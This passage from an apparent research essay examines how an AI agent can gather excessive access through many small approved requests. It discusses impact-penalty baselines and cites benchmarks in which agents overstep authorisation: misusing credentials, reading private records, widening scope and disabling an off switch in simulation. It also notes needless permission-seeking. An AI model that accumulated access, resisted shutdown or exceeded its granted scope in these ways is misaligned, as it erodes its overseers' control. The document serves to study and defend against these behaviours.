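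The inaction baseline is the state that would now exist if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. To avoid further penalties, it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A maintenance agent might similarly repair a failing backup system and then break it again.

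Stepwise inaction avoids both problems. It compares the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase and has no reason to move it back.

Krakovna and colleagues' sushi and vase examples don't involve a long series of approvals, but their baselines also lead to very different assessments of the sixteenth request. Suppose d is the company's risk score.

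| Baseline | What the present state is compared with | Score at the sixteenth request |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The company's systems on the first day | 44, plus any changes other people made |
| Inaction | The systems as they would be if the agent had never acted | 44 |
| Stepwise inaction | The systems as they would be without the sixteenth request | 4 |

The stepwise scores still add up to 44, so an agent that subtracts each one from its reward is penalized for everything it does. The engineer misses the total because she only checks that each score is below her limit, then discards it. White found the same mistake in the self-torturer, who compares every setting with the one just below.

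Subtracting the scores does not produce a sensible stopping point either. Suppose each request is worth 5 points to the task and β is 1. The agent makes all sixteen requests, gaining 80 points and losing 44 to the penalty. If the designer raises β to 1.5, the penalty for requesting permission to change code is 6 points, so the agent stops asking for it. But it still makes every other kind of request, however many it has already made. No value of β makes the agent stop when its total score reaches about 20. To do that, the penalty for each request would have to rise with the total.

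The choice of what to measure matters as much as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' main measure, relative reachability, counts how much harder it has become for the agent to reach states of the world. Its standard form doesn't count states that become easier to reach. Saving a password only makes states easier to reach, so the agent would receive no penalty for it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a measure that would count the password. The designer picks a set of other goals, which can be random, and the agent is penalised for any change, for better or worse, in how well it could pursue them. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an agent about to be switched off could keep its abilities by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues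 confirmed this in a simulated test with the inaction baseline, where agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch and agents penalised for any change left it alone. They also noted that penalising gains can stop an agent from making improvements that people want.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. When it later breaks, it would have broken whatever the agent did at that moment, so the agent is never penalized for it. Scheduling a nightly job that deletes old files has the same kind of delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues propose predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing more after each action, and comparing that with what would happen if it had not taken the action.

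Turner and colleagues give an example of how large the error can be. An agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only other goal in the penalty is to stay on, which is worth 1 point per step, with each later point worth 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now instead of waiting one step gains the agent only 1 point, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. Compared with being off, however, disabling it gains 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 1 when it should be 250. In their experiments, the version of the method that made only this comparison failed the test.

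Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for judging an action. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it. The maintenance agent could reach a similar position once the billing software depends on the agent's nightly jobs. Doing nothing would then cause an outage, and almost any further request would look harmless by comparison.

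These papers are now mainly of historical interest because their experiments used small simulated grids. Krakovna and colleagues admitted that their exact measure was impractical for anything more complex. Later work has tried to make the penalty more usable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner and colleagues' approach to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent is in use, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would help the company only if somebody counted an excessive total as an undesirable outcome, since they would find none if they looked at each request separately.

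### How often agents overstep

Most of the recent evidence concerns agents that do something clearly outside their task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 648 tasks that each offered a legitimate way to finish and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already had the contact record it needed, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

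Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models completed the most tasks, and they overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Overstepping was seldom necessary, since at least one run succeeded without any violation for 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed.

Cao and colleagues designed these tasks so that the result of a permitted action contains a detail that makes an unauthorised next step seem natural. But they count a run as a failure only if a single action breaks a limit, so they did not test for actions that each stay within the limits but add up to a total nobody would have approved. They also describe the benchmark as a stress test, so its percentages do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), which generated scenarios designed to provoke coding agents and found unauthorised extra actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks.

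Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found that the rate of overreach depended heavily on the situation. They took 100 recordings of real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user from there. In one scenario, the agent's own credential no longer works and a colleague's is in a nearby file. The three models they tested misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. But across all three scenarios, the rate of the behaviour they were looking for ranged from 1% to 94%. Most of this overreach was mild, with the models' average scores between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each continuation lasted for at most three exchanges, so the audits could not show what an agent might accumulate over several weeks.

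During longer use inside the company, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The problem could be worse when the instructions stressed persistence. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly over long runs.

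### A scope agreed at the start

The company could decide on the first day what the agent may do, as Quinn's self-torturer decides where to stop. Developers already give their models general rules of this kind. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, includes boundaries for autonomous actions. Models should take extra care with effects that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and ask questions when an action depends on what the user meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

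These rules suit an agent about to delete the wrong files. They give less guidance about saving a password, which is easy to reverse and could well count as filling in a detail. Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as the final authority on the character it wants Claude models to have, but acknowledges that training them is difficult. A company that uses these models still has to set its own limits.

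Clearly stating an agent's limits can greatly reduce the actions it takes without being asked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took no unrequested actions when the prompt spelled out the authorised scope. Without that statement, the rate was 17.1%. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with a written scope may just match its actions against the text instead of working out what the user wants. Matching would be enough if the text covered everything, but an agent might still keep a spare server if nobody had thought to mention servers.

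Some models also ignore explicit limits. When Lim and Neo told the models not to get around file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still sometimes did.

A scope should also specify when each permission ends. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that keep the access they had for one task during later ones, although the user has granted nothing new. It cites the claim that Apple's Siri, which had permission to respond to "Hey Siri", also recorded conversations in which nobody had said the phrase. Apple paid $95 million to settle the case without admitting liability.

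Having the agent plan its own work in advance is not an easy substitute. Cao and colleagues tried a set-up in which the agent makes a plan and then carries it out. With one Qwen model, much of the improvement in safety came from agents accomplishing less. Violations fell from 61% of runs to 8%, but among the runs without violations, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

In the example, a limit on the agent's scope can fail to protect the company even if the agent obeys it. The agent never acts without approval, but it sometimes asks for a wider scope. If the company compares each new scope only with the previous one, the scope can widen in small steps, like the settings on the self-torturer's dial, until it is one the company would have rejected at the start. To prevent this, the company has to keep the original agreement and compare every extension with it.

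### Would anyone have approved all this?

White's rule would let the engineer make that comparison even if nobody had agreed on a scope. She would ask whether each request could be part of a plan the company could reasonably have adopted at the start. The first seven requests pass this test. The eighth brings the total to 22, slightly more than the company would have accepted, so she should refuse it or at least ask someone.

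The rule works better here than on Quinn's dial in one respect, because the company can often undo earlier steps. If the engineer doesn't apply the test until the sixteenth request, she can still cancel passwords and switch off servers until the agent has only what a reasonable plan would have given it.

White's rule is hard for the engineer to apply because it allows people to reconsider when they learn something they could not have foreseen. This happens all the time in maintenance work, where every bug is new and a capable agent can describe one in every request. The engineer therefore has to ask what the new fact is about. A bug in the payments code may show that access to the code is more useful than the company expected, but it doesn't show that holding 44 points of access is any safer.

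After a month of watching the agent do good work, the engineer must also judge what the company would have thought on the first day. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* notes that expecting an agent to behave as it did before affects what users stop checking and how long they leave it unattended. A month without mistakes is evidence that may justify some extra trust. But she may find it hard to tell whether she has learned something about the agent or merely got used to it. It would help to write down on the first day roughly how much access would be too much.

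### A cap on the total

The engineer's fixed limit applies to each request separately. A cap of 20 points on the total would have stopped the agent at its eighth request. The number is somewhat arbitrary, like the self-torturer's line at 250, and the cap will sometimes block a harmless request, but nobody has to argue about whether a total of 22 is worse than 18.

Such a cap is easier to keep than a private resolution because software can enforce it. It can also work as a budget. An agent with 18 points that requests a permission worth 4 could give up a spare server worth 2 to bring its total to 20.

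The cap depends on an accurate count. If one password opens four services, the agent could save that password instead of four separate ones and appear to have reduced its access, though it can still reach all four services. If the company resets the count whenever a new session or a new agent begins, the total can grow without limit.

Rules that allow or block whole kinds of action can't replace keeping count of an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 are necessary and 7 go beyond the user's goals. Both groups include spending money, sending information and deleting things. Blocking all spending would therefore stop something the user needed, while allowing it all would let some overreach through.

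Stricter limits also mean more interruptions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) records 498 cases, 7.5% of the total, in which agents exceeded the scope of their task, but also 81 in which they asked for permission or confirmation when they should have gone ahead.

### Reviewing less often

The engineer might notice the problem if she reviewed the requests in batches, just as Quinn's self-torturer sees more clearly when he compares settings far apart. After eight requests, she would see a rise of 22 points and refuse it. But reviewing in batches is not always enough. If she reviewed four requests at a time and asked only whether another 11 points was acceptable, she could approve all four batches and still reach 44. She needs either to review batches large enough for the rise to look excessive or to compare the current level with the first day's.

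Reviewing less often also gives the agent more time to do damage between reviews. The self-torturer's imagined plan has no such risk, because he compares the settings before he starts. The company could let the agent keep a spare server until the next review, since it can switch the server off later. But the company should still check before the agent deletes data or copies customer records elsewhere.

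Cao and colleagues found that agents most often collected too much data when a run was 20% to 50% complete. They tended to expand the task, or to continue past the intended time, at 60% to 80%, and to use unauthorised tools later still. A single review at the halfway point would therefore miss most of the later problems, and much of the excess data would already have been collected.

### Charging each request for its risk

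Instead of setting a limit, the company could estimate the expected harm of each request and approve it only if the benefit is greater. Kagan's argument about collective harm suggests assigning each contribution an equal share of the total harm. For an agent's access, this can misjudge the harm of a request, because passwords and servers are more dangerous together.

Suppose the agent copies every saved password to every spare server. Each server has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, and a thief who breaks in gets all the passwords, which costs the company $50,000 per password. The agent asks for one password and one server at a time.

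| Passwords and servers | Chance of a break-in | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Added by the latest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | $50,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 2 | 1.99% | $100,000 | $1,990 | $1,490 |
| 3 | 2.97% | $150,000 | $4,455 | $2,465 |
| 4 | 3.94% | $200,000 | $7,881 | $3,426 |

If the engineer judges each pair as though the agent had nothing else, she puts that pair's cost at $500. Her four estimates add up to $2,000, about a quarter of the true total. If each pair saves the company $2,000 a year, she approves all four.

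Splitting the $7,881 equally among the four pairs does not help either. Each share is about $1,970, so every pair still seems worth having, and the company gains $119 a year overall. If the engineer instead counts what each pair adds to the existing risk, she approves the first two and refuses the third, and the company gains $2,010. An equal share makes sense for someone who has no idea how many others will contribute, but the engineer can look up what the agent already holds.

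Reliable figures like these would mostly resolve the puzzle, because the engineer would have a definite best stopping point, as in Elson's precise version of the dial. In practice, she would have to guess the chance of a break-in. As with the buffers in meat production, another safeguard might keep one more password from adding much risk, or that password might be the one that matters. Some of what the company would have refused on the first day is also hard to price, such as depending on an agent that nobody can switch off without stopping the billing.
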